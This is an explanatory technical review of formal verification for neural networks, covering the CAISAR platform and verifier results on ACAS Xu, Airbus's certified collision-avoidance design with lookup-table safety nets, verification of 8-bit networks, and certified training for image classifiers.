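CAISAR supports α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, SAVer (for support vector machines), AIMOS, and the general-purpose logic solvers CVC5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo. AIMOS only runs tests, so a pass does not prove that a property holds. CAISAR also handles gradient-boosted tree models, through a separate route.

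WhyML can express some requirements that CAISAR cannot directly verify. CAISAR has to know the length of every vector before verification starts. It also cannot directly handle statements that alternate "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every encounter there is a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft apart", because VNN-LIB has no quantifiers.

### Folding part of the question into the network

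CAISAR's main technical idea is to move parts of a specification into the ONNX graph. According to the team's June 2024 announcement of CAISAR 2.0, users could already write properties about several networks, but earlier versions could not turn them into queries for a verifier. Version 2.0 added this step, which relies on verifiers accepting many more operations in an ONNX file than in a VNN-LIB file.

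Alberti and colleagues illustrate it with two networks. Network $nn_1$ has one input, $nn_2$ has two, and each has one output. The property is that, for all $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\epsilon$ within given bounds,

$$nn_2(nn_1(x_1),\ x_1 + \epsilon) + nn_1(x_0) > 0$$

The formula contains a sum on an input, two different networks, and a network that feeds another. CAISAR builds a new network, $nn_3$, with the three inputs $x_0$, $x_1$ and $\epsilon$:

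1. Three "gather" nodes pick the individual values out of the input vector.
2. An addition node computes $x_1 + \epsilon$.
3. A copy of $nn_1$ takes $x_1$ as its input.
4. A "concat" node joins that copy's output and $x_1 + \epsilon$ into one vector, which feeds a copy of $nn_2$.
5. Another copy of $nn_1$ takes $x_0$ as its input.
6. A final addition node adds the outputs of steps 4 and 5.

The remaining property is $nn_3(x_0, x_1, \epsilon) > 0$ for inputs within the same bounds. It concerns one network and fits VNN-LIB.

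Bounding each network separately and combining the results, instead of merging the networks first, loses information. For example, let $nn_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $nn_2(a, b) = a - b$, with $x_0$ in $[1, 2]$, $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and $\epsilon$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Separately, $nn_1(x_1)$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x_1 + \epsilon$ in $[-0.1, 1.1]$, so $nn_2$ might be as low as -1.1. Adding $nn_1(x_0)$, which is at least 1, gives a lower bound of -0.1, too low to show that the sum is positive. In the merged network $nn_3$, $x_1$ appears twice and cancels, leaving $x_0 - \epsilon$, which is at least 0.9. A zonotope analysis finds this bound because both occurrences of $x_1$ share a noise symbol.

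CAISAR searches the formula from the top down for terms that its network graph can express but VNN-LIB cannot. It adds the corresponding nodes to the graph and replaces each term in the formula with the new network's output. Users can save the resulting ONNX file and inspect the graph.

In principle this works for anything that ONNX can compute, including an if-then-else, but few verifiers support if-then-else, and handling it would mean splitting the formula into many cases. CAISAR therefore uses only simple arithmetic. It also treats each value as a separate one-element node. Verifiers are fastest on large matrices, so Alberti and colleagues expected these small nodes to slow them down.

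### Results on ACAS Xu

The main experiment measured that slowdown on the ten ACAS Xu properties, each checked on a single network. It compared the usual version of each property, in normalised units, with one in which CAISAR builds the unit conversions into the network. The table gives the outcome and the time in seconds. Maraboupy is the Python interface to Marabou.

| Property | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, original units | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, original units | maraboupy, normalised | maraboupy, original units |
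|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved (8) | proved (11) | proved (4) | proved (4) | proved (5) | timeout |
| 2 | proved (19) | proved (38) | proved (4) | crash | proved (26) | timeout |
| 3 | timeout | timeout | proved (4) | proved (4) | timeout | timeout |
| 4 | proved (25) | timeout | proved (4) | proved (4) | proved (36) | wrong |
| 5 | timeout | timeout | proved (4) | proved (5) | proved (93) | wrong |
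| 6 | proved (156) | timeout | proved (7) | crash | proved (566) | timeout |
| 7 | timeout | timeout | refuted (119) | crash | timeout | timeout |
| 8 | timeout | timeout | refuted (4) | refuted (4) | refuted (8) | timeout |
| 9 | proved (61) | timeout | proved (6) | proved (9) | proved (222) | wrong |
| 10 | proved (13) | timeout | proved (4) | proved (5) | wrong | wrong |

PyRAT settled six properties in normalised units but only two in the original units. It gave no wrong answers, so the translation appears to preserve the meaning of the properties, but the translation made most of them too slow to prove. Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the added nodes.

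The extra nodes probably don't explain the whole slowdown. If they only made each analysis slower, every property should slow down by a similar factor. Property 1 took 1.4 times as long and property 2 twice as long, while property 10 went from 13 seconds to more than 240. PyRAT must have needed many more analyses for some properties, and the paper doesn't investigate why. The choice of which input to cut may be one reason. PyRAT's ReCIPH score should not depend on units, because writing a range in feet makes it larger and its coefficient smaller by the same factor. But a rule that cuts the widest range would nearly always choose the distance in feet over an angle in radians.

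PyRAT's four timeouts on the normalised properties are also weak evidence of how well it can perform. It missed only one ACAS Xu problem in the 2025 competition, so the settings or hardware in the CAISAR experiment were presumably less favourable.

Nnenum was much faster and settled all ten properties in normalised units. It found a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex had left undecided. In the original units it settled seven properties and crashed on the other three because of a known bug in its ONNX parser.

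The maraboupy results are the most worrying, because all four answers it returned in the original units were counterexamples to properties that nnenum had proved. It also refuted property 10 in normalised units, although Marabou itself proved that property. Maraboupy printed warnings about its floating-point arithmetic on property 10, and Alberti and colleagues suspect a precision mismatch, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. Marabou itself could not run any of the ten properties in the original units because it does not support the concat node.

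### Support vector machines and pairs of networks

CAISAR can apply the same translation to a different kind of model, the support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples called support vectors. For two classes, it computes a weighted sum of these comparisons and adds a constant, and the sign of the result decides the class. With ten classes, a common scheme trains one such classifier for each of the 45 pairs and picks the class that wins the most pairs.

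These calculations can all be written as a network graph. One layer multiplies the input by the support vectors, the next computes the 45 sums, a "sign" operation picks each winner, and a last layer counts the wins. CAISAR builds this graph, so any existing verifier that accepts its operations can analyse an SVM.

Alberti and colleagues checked an SVM that classifies handwritten digits for local robustness around ten images. They compared PyRAT, working on CAISAR's graph, with SAVer, a verifier built for SVMs. Both found the SVM robust around the same eight images and not around the other two. PyRAT took 18 to 22 seconds per image and SAVer about 45 milliseconds, so PyRAT was roughly 450 times slower. PyRAT took about the same time whether or not the SVM was robust, which suggests that it spent most of that time on fixed work such as building and loading the graph.

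Agreement on ten images is modest evidence that the translation is correct. Speed matters less here because SAVer only handles robustness and no longer appears to be under active development. Twenty seconds would be a good result for any other property of an SVM.

The verifiers did worst on properties that involve two networks, although these are the strongest argument for CAISAR. One such property requires that changing a first network's input by up to 0.01 does not change the class chosen by a second network that reads the first one's output. PyRAT and nnenum both ran for an hour without an answer. Maraboupy reported the property as false, but it made errors on ACAS Xu, so this result needs to be checked with another verifier. The other property requires two five-input networks to agree to within 0.125 over the whole input range, and every verifier timed out on it.

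### What the extra expressiveness buys

Engineers can therefore use CAISAR to pose questions that the verifiers mostly cannot yet answer. Alberti and colleagues accept this and defend the platform partly by pointing to the history of ordinary software verification, which also began with tools for simple properties. Platforms such as Why3 later broke complicated requirements into pieces that those tools could handle. Alberti and colleagues hope that harder specifications will give verifier developers a target. VNN-LIB 2.0 offers some support for this hope, since the common format now covers properties that involve several networks.

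CAISAR also makes the requirement readable, which is a better argument for using it because this benefit doesn't depend on future progress. A reviewer can compare 55947.691 feet and 1500, in the original units, directly with the requirement, and can check the conversion. The conversion constants can still be wrong, but they are now in the specification, where someone may notice the error.

For ACAS Xu, though, the slowdown looks avoidable. Normalisation only shifts and scales each input, so a box in feet corresponds exactly to a box in normalised units, apart from rounding. A compiler could convert the bounds, as people have done by hand for years, and leave the network unchanged, so the verifier would solve the same problem as before. Graph editing is worth the overhead when no such shortcut exists, as in the $nn_3$ example. Alberti and colleagues call it an open question how much of a specification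 belongs inside the network.

Running several verifiers on one specification has already proved useful. Comparing Maraboupy's results with those of nnenum, PyRAT and Marabou revealed its false counterexamples. Girard-Satabin and colleagues said this ability distinguished CAISAR from DNNV, an earlier platform that also translates between formats but does not combine verifiers' results. They also wanted CAISAR to choose a suitable verifier automatically, so that users would not need to know that nnenum is fast on ACAS Xu but useless for an SVM. Three years later, Alberti and colleagues still listed this feature as work in progress.

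Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR works with existing verifiers without modifying them, but *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software released with an earlier version of the paper, contains patches for two of them. One removes Marabou's requirement that all inputs have the same shape. The other lets an input appear more than once in a network that nnenum analyses, as $x_1$ does in $nn_3$. The team admitted that this "somewhat contradicts" its claim, and added that the patches affect only the part of each program that reads the problem. That is fair, but an engineer who downloads the standard versions of these verifiers may not get the published results.

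CAISAR has gained features since those experiments. OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), the changelog in the archive of the language CAISAR is written in, records support for quantised networks in June 2025 and for global robustness in December 2025. Quantised networks matter for aircraft because their computers often use 8-bit arithmetic. Checking global robustness usually requires comparing two runs of the same network. The archive has since added version 6.0. None of these releases comes with published measurements showing whether verifiers can now settle the two-network properties.

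### Vehicle, and the case for a new language

CAISAR's closest rival is Vehicle, a specification language from a group of mostly British researchers. Cordeiro and colleagues compare the two against a list of five features that they want from a verification tool:

| Feature | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Precise definition of what a specification means | yes | yes |
| Help with the embedding gap | no | yes |
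| Help with the gap between the verified network and the deployed program | yes | no |
| Proofs that a separate program can check | no | no |
| Training the network to satisfy the specification | no | yes |

The second row is surprising because Alberti and colleagues present CAISAR as a way to bridge the embedding gap, and two of the researchers behind the table work at CEA. The timing does not explain it, because CAISAR's ACAS Xu example has included explicit normalisation functions since version 2.0, released half a year before the comparison appeared.

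The likelier explanation is that Vehicle covers more of the steps between verifying a network and verifying the system that contains it. Its users define the conversions $e$ and $u$ in the specification, much as in CAISAR. But Vehicle can also export the resulting property $\Phi$ to Agda, a proof assistant, where a person can use it to prove a property $\Psi$ of the surrounding program. For a collision-avoidance system, that is the step from "the network gives the right advisory here" to "the aircraft stays clear". CAISAR's published examples stop at $\Phi$. CAISAR might one day support proofs of $\Psi$ too, since Why3 was made for proving programs, but nobody has yet published such a proof with it.

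The third row makes CAISAR look slightly better than it is. Its specifications use floating-point types, unlike those of most tools, but the ACAS Xu experiment shows that precision errors can still arise between the specification, the network and the verifier.

Vehicle also has a stricter type system. It can include a vector's size in its type, so it rejects 6 inputs to a 5-input network before verification begins. WhyML cannot do this, so a CAISAR user has to state the length as an ordinary condition. But Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers and cannot make several work together. Given how unevenly the verifiers performed on ACAS Xu, this is a serious disadvantage for anyone who needs an answer now.

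Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally replace both with a single language for training networks, stating their properties and proving them. They concede that existing tools are too far ahead for this to happen soon. They propose the more modest step of keeping the separate tools and giving each a formally defined interface, so that a compiler can pass a problem from one to the next without changing its meaning. Maraboupy's errors are a small example of what can happen when those interfaces are informal.

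## How did Airbus and its partners design a neural collision-avoidance system for certification?

In three papers between 2021 and 2024, Airbus and its partners designed a collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network wherever a verifier has shown that the network agrees with the lookup table, and uses the table everywhere else. The system needs the table because, however good the verifier, some inputs will remain for which nobody has proved that the ACAS Xu networks behave correctly.

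Mathieu Damour and nine co-authors, including Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus and Claire Pagetti of ONERA, presented the design in 2021 in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. ANITI lists the DEEL certification group and Collins as collaborators. Five of the ten, including Gauffriau and Pagetti, wrote the certification argument in a second paper in 2022. CEA List contributed to the third paper, in 2024, for which PyRAT verified networks that compute with 8-bit integers. Christophe Gabreau co-wrote all three papers.

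### A network with a table behind it

The design addresses two problems with ACAS Xu, which has to choose an advisory every second. Its 4 GB table is too big for aircraft computers, and the small Stanford networks sometimes give different advisories from the table.

Damour's team treated the table as the specification, because it belongs to the ACAS Xu standard that authorities already recognise. In their view, the ten properties of Katz and colleagues are not enough for certification, partly because nothing links them explicitly to that standard. Their design has three parts:

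- **The networks** handle most situations.
- **The safety net** is a conventional component that holds an extract of the table for the situations where the proof failed.
- **The check module** decides, each second, which of the two to use.

The team trained its networks on the whole table and evaluated them on the same data, because the aim was to memorise the table as faithfully as possible. This is normally bad practice, since a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

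The networks performed worst at short range. Below 5,000 feet, the scores jump from 0 to 15,000, and networks are poor at reproducing jumps. Closer still, the scores of competing advisories are almost equal, so a tiny error can change which advisory is selected. Short-range encounters also matter most. Above 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", while below 5,000 feet 74% are strong turns.

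### One cell, step by step

The table's grid points divide the input space into cells, which are boxes with a grid point at every corner. The team considered only encounters at the same altitude and fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left distance, angle to the intruder and relative heading as the three inputs. This gives 304,000 cells with eight corners each.

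A network passes in a cell $l$ if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at a corner:

$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{LUT}(l)$$

For example, a cell might cover intruders 4,000 to 4,500 feet away and slightly to the right. The numbers are invented, but the example follows the team's steps.

1. Read the table at the eight corners. Suppose it gives weak left at five of them and strong left at three. The network may then answer weak left or strong left anywhere in the cell.
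2. Run a quick analysis with DeepPoly. The lowest score wins, so the analysis looks at how far each forbidden score stays above the score for weak left. Suppose the lower bounds on these gaps are 600 for clear of conflict, 350 for weak right and 40 for strong right. All are positive, so no forbidden advisory can win, and the cell passes.
3. If the last bound were -40, DeepPoly could not decide. The team would then run Reluplex or Planet, which are slower but complete verifiers.
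4. If they don't produce a proof either, add the cell to the safety net.

In flight, the check module finds the cell that contains the current situation. If the cell is on the list, the system uses the table extract; otherwise, it runs the network.

DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for all 304,000 cells. Reluplex and Planet then took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network, for the cells DeepPoly had left undecided. The hard cells were mostly those where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

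On 87% of the cells, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a proof there means that the network always gives the table's advisory. The other cells lie on a boundary between advisories, where the property is weaker. If the table gives clear of conflict at one corner and strong left at another, the network may output clear of conflict even next to the strong left corner. The team's claim that the outputs will be exactly the same as the table's is therefore too strong for these cells.

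### How much can the verifiers prove?

For each failed cell, the safety net stores the lowest and highest corners. Each corner has three four-byte coordinates, so a cell's location takes 24 bytes. The table's scores at the corners take additional memory. The locations took 974 kB with the Stanford networks, which corresponds to about 40,000 cells, or 13% of the total. They took only about 4 kB, for some 170 cells, with two networks that the team trained itself, one with the Stanford shape and the other with layers that narrow from 128 units to 16.

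Fixing the speeds made the problem much smaller. With the speeds allowed to vary, there are 36,784,000 cells, 121 times as many, which would fit eleven speed intervals for each aircraft. The team argued that the fixed pair of speeds is usually the worst case, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly, but this does not prove that it always is.

In 2023, ANITI reported results for both versions on four networks. The labels in the first column are ANITI's and appear to refer to different training methods.

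| Network | Cells proved, fixed speeds | Time | Cells proved, varying speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 254,670 (84%) | 5 days | – | over a year |
| adversarial | 286,023 (94%) | 17 hours | 34,352,549 (93.4%) | 29 days |
| Corner | 272,212 (90%) | 32 hours | – | over a month |
| deellip | 280,000 (92%) | 26 minutes | 34,173,698 (92.9%) | 3 days |

The choice of network affects the verification time more than the share of cells proved. With fixed speeds, verifying the "deellip" network took about 1/280 as long as verifying the Reluplex network, and more of its cells passed. Its name matches a DEEL software library for training networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes. Such training would make a network easier to verify because the bounds stay tighter.

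The percentages hardly drop when the speeds vary, but the number of failed cells becomes a problem. The adversarial network leaves 2.4 million cells unproved. A cell with five inputs needs 40 bytes, so their coordinates alone would take up about 97 MB, roughly 40 times as much as all 45 Stanford networks. That is still far less than 4 GB, but most of the memory used would then go to the safety net.

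### The argument for an authority

A table of proved cells doesn't by itself show that an aircraft system is safe. Damour's team therefore built an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence about its design and testing. Their notation has five main elements:

- a claim, such as "the network is robust"
- the evidence for it
- the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim
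- the backing, which explains why that reasoning is reliable
- defeaters, which are circumstances that would make the claim false.

The full case for the hybrid system has about 120 elements. In the part on robustness, the claim is that the designers have identified and mitigated the situations where the network gives wrong answers. The evidence is the verdict for every cell. This supports the claim because the cells cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is designed to work, and the safety net takes over in every cell that lacks a proof.

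Another part deals with a defeater, a reason the argument might fail. A network's lack of transparency might call for further validation, the team considered, even if the network faithfully copies a table that authorities have accepted. The team therefore developed simulation tests that compare the complete system with the original table-based one in flight encounters.

In their 2022 paper *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues turned this kind of argument into reusable patterns and applied them to ACAS Xu. They aimed the patterns at ED-324/ARP6983, the guidance on machine learning that a joint European and American working group was still drafting. They stressed that the paper was their own free interpretation of a draft that might change. It shows how engineers close to the process expected the argument to look, but it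 is not evidence that an authority would accept it.

The verifiers are a weak point in the case. If a verifier wrongly marks a cell as proved, the check module will use the network in a cell where its output may contradict the table. PyRAT's sound mode would support the case better than Reluplex, which has no guarantee against rounding errors.

### Verifying the 8-bit version

The 2021 networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantising a network, which means storing its numbers as small integers, can make it smaller and faster. With one byte per parameter, the 45 Stanford networks would shrink from 2.4 MB to about 0.6 MB. But quantising also rounds the weights. If the smallest step between weights is 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. A proof about the original network may therefore not hold for the quantised one.

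According to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), an 8-bit ACAS Xu network can predict paths more than 13 miles away from those the floating-point network predicts.

The 2024 study, by Gabreau and seven co-authors, therefore verified the 8-bit networks directly. Lemesle, who also worked on that study, describes PyRAT's part in it with his colleagues in the PyRAT paper. The networks use an ONNX operation called QLinearMatMul, which multiplies matrices of integers. Leaving out some constant offsets, it computes each output as

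$$q_y = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{s_x s_w}{s_y} \sum_j q_{w,j}\, q_{x,j}\right)$$

Here $q_x$ and $q_w$ are the 8-bit inputs and weights, and each $s$ is a scale, the real value of one integer step. The sum is exact because, even with 50 inputs, its magnitude cannot exceed 819,200, which fits in a 32-bit integer. Rounding happens only when the computer multiplies the sum by the ratio of scales and converts the result back to 8 bits. Lemesle and colleagues say that PyRAT's guarantee covers the floating-point error of these remaining operations.

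The conversion to integers was new to PyRAT. Its graph is a staircase, flat between steps and jumping by 1 at each of them. PyRAT distinguishes two cases:

- If the whole range of the value lies on one step, the output is a known constant. A value between 3.1 and 3.4 always rounds to 3.
- If the range includes a jump, PyRAT encloses the staircase in a sloping strip, $y = x + 0.5\,e_{\text{new}}$, with a new noise symbol between -1 and 1.

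For a value between 3.1 and 7.9, the strip gives a range from 2.6 to 8.4, while the true outputs run from 3 to 8. PyRAT also runs the box domain alongside, which can restore the exact range.

The published formula is inconsistent, because one side centres the strip on $x$ and the other on $x + 0.5$. For rounding to the nearest integer, the strip should be centred on $x$. Centring it on $x + 0.5$ would be unsound, because 2.4 rounds to 2 but the strip would run from 2.4 to 3.4. This is probably a misprint, but readers can't check which version PyRAT uses without its source code.

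Quantisation also makes the analysis less precise. Even a ReLU whose input stays positive adds a noise symbol if its range includes a jump between quantisation steps. Splitting the cell into smaller boxes narrows the ranges, so more values stay on a single step. Lemesle and colleagues report that input splitting improved the verification of the ODD, but they don't say by how much or what share of cells PyRAT proved.

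If the inputs are also 8-bit integers, it may be simpler to run the network on every possible input and compare each answer with the table. Three inputs have only $2^{24}$ combinations, about 17 million. Five have $2^{40}$, about a trillion, which would take much more computing but is conceivable. However, the networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, so 256 levels would be about 240 feet apart, which is coarse for a system meant to keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart.

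As in 2021, Airbus used the results in a hybrid system, which runs the quantised network where PyRAT has verified it. The study also set out a certification approach that follows ED-324/ARP6983.

### From the verified network to the program on board

The compiled program on an aircraft can still differ from the network PyRAT verified, for instance by adding numbers in a different order. DO-178C, the ordinary aviation software standard, also calls for engineers to trace the code to its requirements and bound its running time.

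ONERA's ACETONE takes the description of a trained network and generates C code for it. Iryna De Albuquerque Silva developed it in her doctoral thesis, supervised by Pagetti. ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024) describes how she first defined every type of layer as a mathematical function, to give the code a precise standard to meet. ACETONE then generates code that is meant to compute the same function, can be traced back to the description, and has a predictable running time.

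She tried three ways of generating the code. The first used a general-purpose routine that found each layer through a pointer, an address looked up while the program runs. The second wrote each layer's code directly into the program, and the third also unrolled the loops, repeating their contents instead of jumping back. She chose the second because timing-analysis software can follow it.

The table shows the effect of this choice by comparing ACETONE with two other generators on an ACAS Xu network with the tapered shape from the 2021 paper. The worst-case time comes from OTAWA, which calculates an upper bound on the number of processor cycles without running the code.

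| Code generator | Measured time (cycles) | Worst-case bound (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 533,767 | 6,128,253 |
| uTVM, static version | 681,708 | 6,765,413 |
| Keras2C | 1,104,134 | 36,838,054 |

Keras2C took about twice as long as ACETONE, but its worst-case bound was six times as high. Keras2C uses pointers, so OTAWA has to count every call as if it ran the slowest layer. The measured times and the bounds are for different processors, so their ratio does not show how pessimistic the bounds are. At 100 million cycles per second, ACETONE's bound would be about 0.06 seconds, well within the one second available for each decision.

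According to ANITI's slides, the generated code and the original network agree to the order of $10^{-6}$. The developers measured that difference in tests, so it is not a proven limit. In most cells it would be harmless, because the winning score is far ahead. An engineer could protect the other cells by having the verifier pass a cell only if every forbidden score is above an allowed one by a clear margin. Integer arithmetic makes the task easier, because a sum of integers gives the same result in any order as long as it doesn't overflow.

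Larger networks may need several processor cores or a GPU, and splitting the calculation between them can introduce new differences between the program and the network. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) propose extending NNEF, an exchange format for neural networks, to also specify how to divide the calculation, which ONNX files do not. They show how to implement such a description on an NVIDIA Xavier, a small computer with a GPU.

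### Agreement at every moment is not safety over a flight

Like the ten properties, all these proofs concern single decisions. In flight, the decisions form a closed loop because each advisory changes the network's next input. A series of individually acceptable advisories could still end in a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022) found in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the early ACAS Xu networks can be unsafe even under assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A system that is unsafe under these conditions can't be safe over a wider range of conditions that includes them.

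They worked backwards from the collision, which they defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left:

1. Divide all the possible collision states into small pieces. Each piece covers a range of positions, speeds and headings, with one previous advisory.
2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the states in which the network would really have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
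4. Repeat this for the second before. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, then there is a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

If the search runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If it finds a path, the original network may behave differently from the rounded one, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions with the original networks too. They did prove the rounded system safe under stricter assumptions about the drone's speed.

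Bak and Tran's positive result is weaker than their negative one because they check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran explain that standard methods could extend their analysis to continuous time. Missed collisions don't weaken the counterexamples they did find.

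If the collisions happen because the networks depart from the table, a safety net would prevent many of them. But if the table itself permits them, a faithful copy would too. Bak and Tran tested the networks without a safety net, so their result doesn't settle whether the objection also applies to the Airbus design. Their method only needs to run the controller on a list of inputs, so in principle someone could run the same search on the hybrid system or on the table.

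The closest French work is by Arthur Clavière, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Clavière and colleagues, works forwards from a set of starting positions. It calculates the aircraft's movement with numerical methods that bound their own error, and uses abstract interpretation to enclose the network's possible advisories. To make ACAS Xu manageable, the team split the starting positions into groups and analysed them in parallel.

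This approach can prove safety in continuous time, including between decisions. But the sets grow as the analysis proceeds, and an inconclusive result for one group of starting positions doesn't mean that a collision is possible there. Bak and Tran found collisions with the early networks, so no sound method can prove those networks safe from every starting position under conditions that include those collisions.

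The 2021 paper already listed simulation and reachability analysis of this kind among the evidence still to come. ISAE-SUPAERO also has a doctoral project on verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which Boniol describes as work in progress in *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*.

### The German test of safety nets

The most systematic study of safety nets comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and has no French authors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues looked for the network that gives the smallest combined size of network and table. They noted that the French papers did not disclose enough for others to reproduce the results, and released their own code and trained networks.

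Airbus and its partners used two simplified open-source systems from Stanford, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. Their method needs no verifier because they run the network on every grid point of the lookup table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. Even a very poor network would be safe in this sense, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

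Christensen and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of units and the activation function, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU beat two newer activation functions. Networks that learned only the winning advisory did better than those that learned all the scores, the opposite of what Damour's team had found. Christensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the network shapes, since the French team had tried that option on only one wide network.

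| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight-management computer. But the 4 GiB is for a much larger system. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and each of its 40 parts has about 54,000 grid points, compared with an estimated 1.2 billion for a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues say that their totals are not estimates for a real product.

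A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advisories. At one byte per grid point, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding safety nets. It would give the same guarantee, because the safety net also keeps only the winning advisory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, modestly smaller than the list. For tables this small, the neural network saves little or no memory. Any real advantage would have to come from larger tables, which the study doesn't test.

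Its guarantee is also narrower than the French one, because it holds only at the grid points, while the French proofs cover every point inside a cell. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point.

Neither method matches the original system exactly between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate between the scores of neighbouring grid points. Suppose advisory A scores 0 at one point and 10 at the next, B scores 10 and then 0, and C scores 4 at both. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so it chooses A at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, A and B both score 5, so it chooses C. A system that rounds to the nearest grid point would never choose C there. The French test would not allow C either, because C doesn't have the lowest score at any corner of the cell, so a network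 that copied the interpolated table perfectly would fail the test in that cell.

Published figures for the size of the French system also differ. Christensen and colleagues put the safety nets of the best 2021 networks at 162 kB and 39 kB, while the 2021 paper gives about 4 kB for each. They put the networks at 122 to 218 MB, but 45 networks of the Stanford shape should need 2.4 MB. Nobody outside the project can tell which figures are right without the original files.

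## How far do the proofs reach when the input is a camera image?

The Airbus collision-avoidance design relies on a table of correct answers and an input space small enough to divide into cells, and a camera function has neither. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and Lemesle and colleagues note that industry considers such an image small. Engineers therefore usually take a sample of images, try to prove local robustness around each one, and report the share for which the proof succeeds.

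### Training networks that are easier to prove

PyRAT proved the CIFAR-100 classifier robust on only 32 of 100 images, but it did much better in the Confiance.ai programme, on images with 49 times as many pixels. The networks there reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them locally robust to small perturbations on more than 90% of the test set. If both figures refer to the same images, the networks were both correct and provably robust on at least 85% of them.

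To handle such images, PyRAT's developers had to reduce its memory use and run it on a GPU, which gives up the guarantee against rounding errors. The project also trained the networks to be easier to verify. Lemesle and colleagues call the perturbations small but don't give their size, which makes the result hard to compare with others because the share of images proved depends heavily on that size. In the runway experiment described below, doubling the noise cuts the share from 97% to 28%. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* also mentions work with Renault on images of welds from a car production line, but gives no figures.

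The training method is called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on each example. Certified training uses the worst answer that the bounds allow:

1. Put a box of size $\epsilon$ around a training image.
2. Push the box through the network, usually with interval arithmetic.
3. Give the correct class its lower bound and every other class its upper bound.
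4. Compute the loss on those scores, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a network with two classes gives an image a score of 5 for the correct class and 2 for the other. A standard loss is $\log(1 + e^{2-5})$, or about 0.05, so ordinary training would hardly change the weights. If the bounds on the scores are $[1, 9]$ for the correct class and $[-2, 6]$ for the other, the worst case is 1 against 6, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{6-1})$, or about 5. Training on this loss keeps changing the weights until the two ranges no longer overlap, as a proof of robustness requires.

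This makes the network more stable and also tightens simple bounds. Durand illustrates the looseness of boxes with repeated rotations by 45 degrees. Each rotation leaves a square the same size, but the upright box around it grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.4), so after ten rotations the computed box is 32 times too wide. Ordinary training does not discourage weights that behave like this.

A tutorial from Aidge, an open-source platform for running networks on embedded hardware, shows the effect on a small scale. In Eclipse Aidge's *Robustness Verification and the effect of Post Training Quantization*, two networks of the same shape classify handwritten digits, and one of them had certified training. The perturbation is 4/256 of the pixel range, a figure that tells us nothing about the size used in the Confiance.ai experiment. The tutorial reports percentages, which correspond to these counts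 out of 192 test images:

| Network | Correct | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 190 | 55 | 55 | 82 |
| Certified training | 190 | 184 | 6 | 2 |
| Ordinary training, 8-bit version | 189 | 0 | 4 | 188 |
| Certified training, 8-bit version | 190 | 165 | 2 | 25 |

These proofs use zonotopes. With plain boxes, the analysis proved nothing about the ordinary network, but for the other network it verified only one image fewer than with zonotopes.

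The certified network has 19 fewer proofs after quantisation, but this comparison mixes the effect of quantisation with that of a perturbation twice as large relative to the pixel range. For the 8-bit networks, the tutorial's code scales the pixels to run from 0 to 127 and sets the perturbation to 4, which is 3.1% of the range instead of 1.6%. Counterexamples for the ordinary network fell from 55 to 4, but this doesn't show that the 8-bit version is safer, because attacks that follow the gradient probably work badly on a network full of rounding steps.

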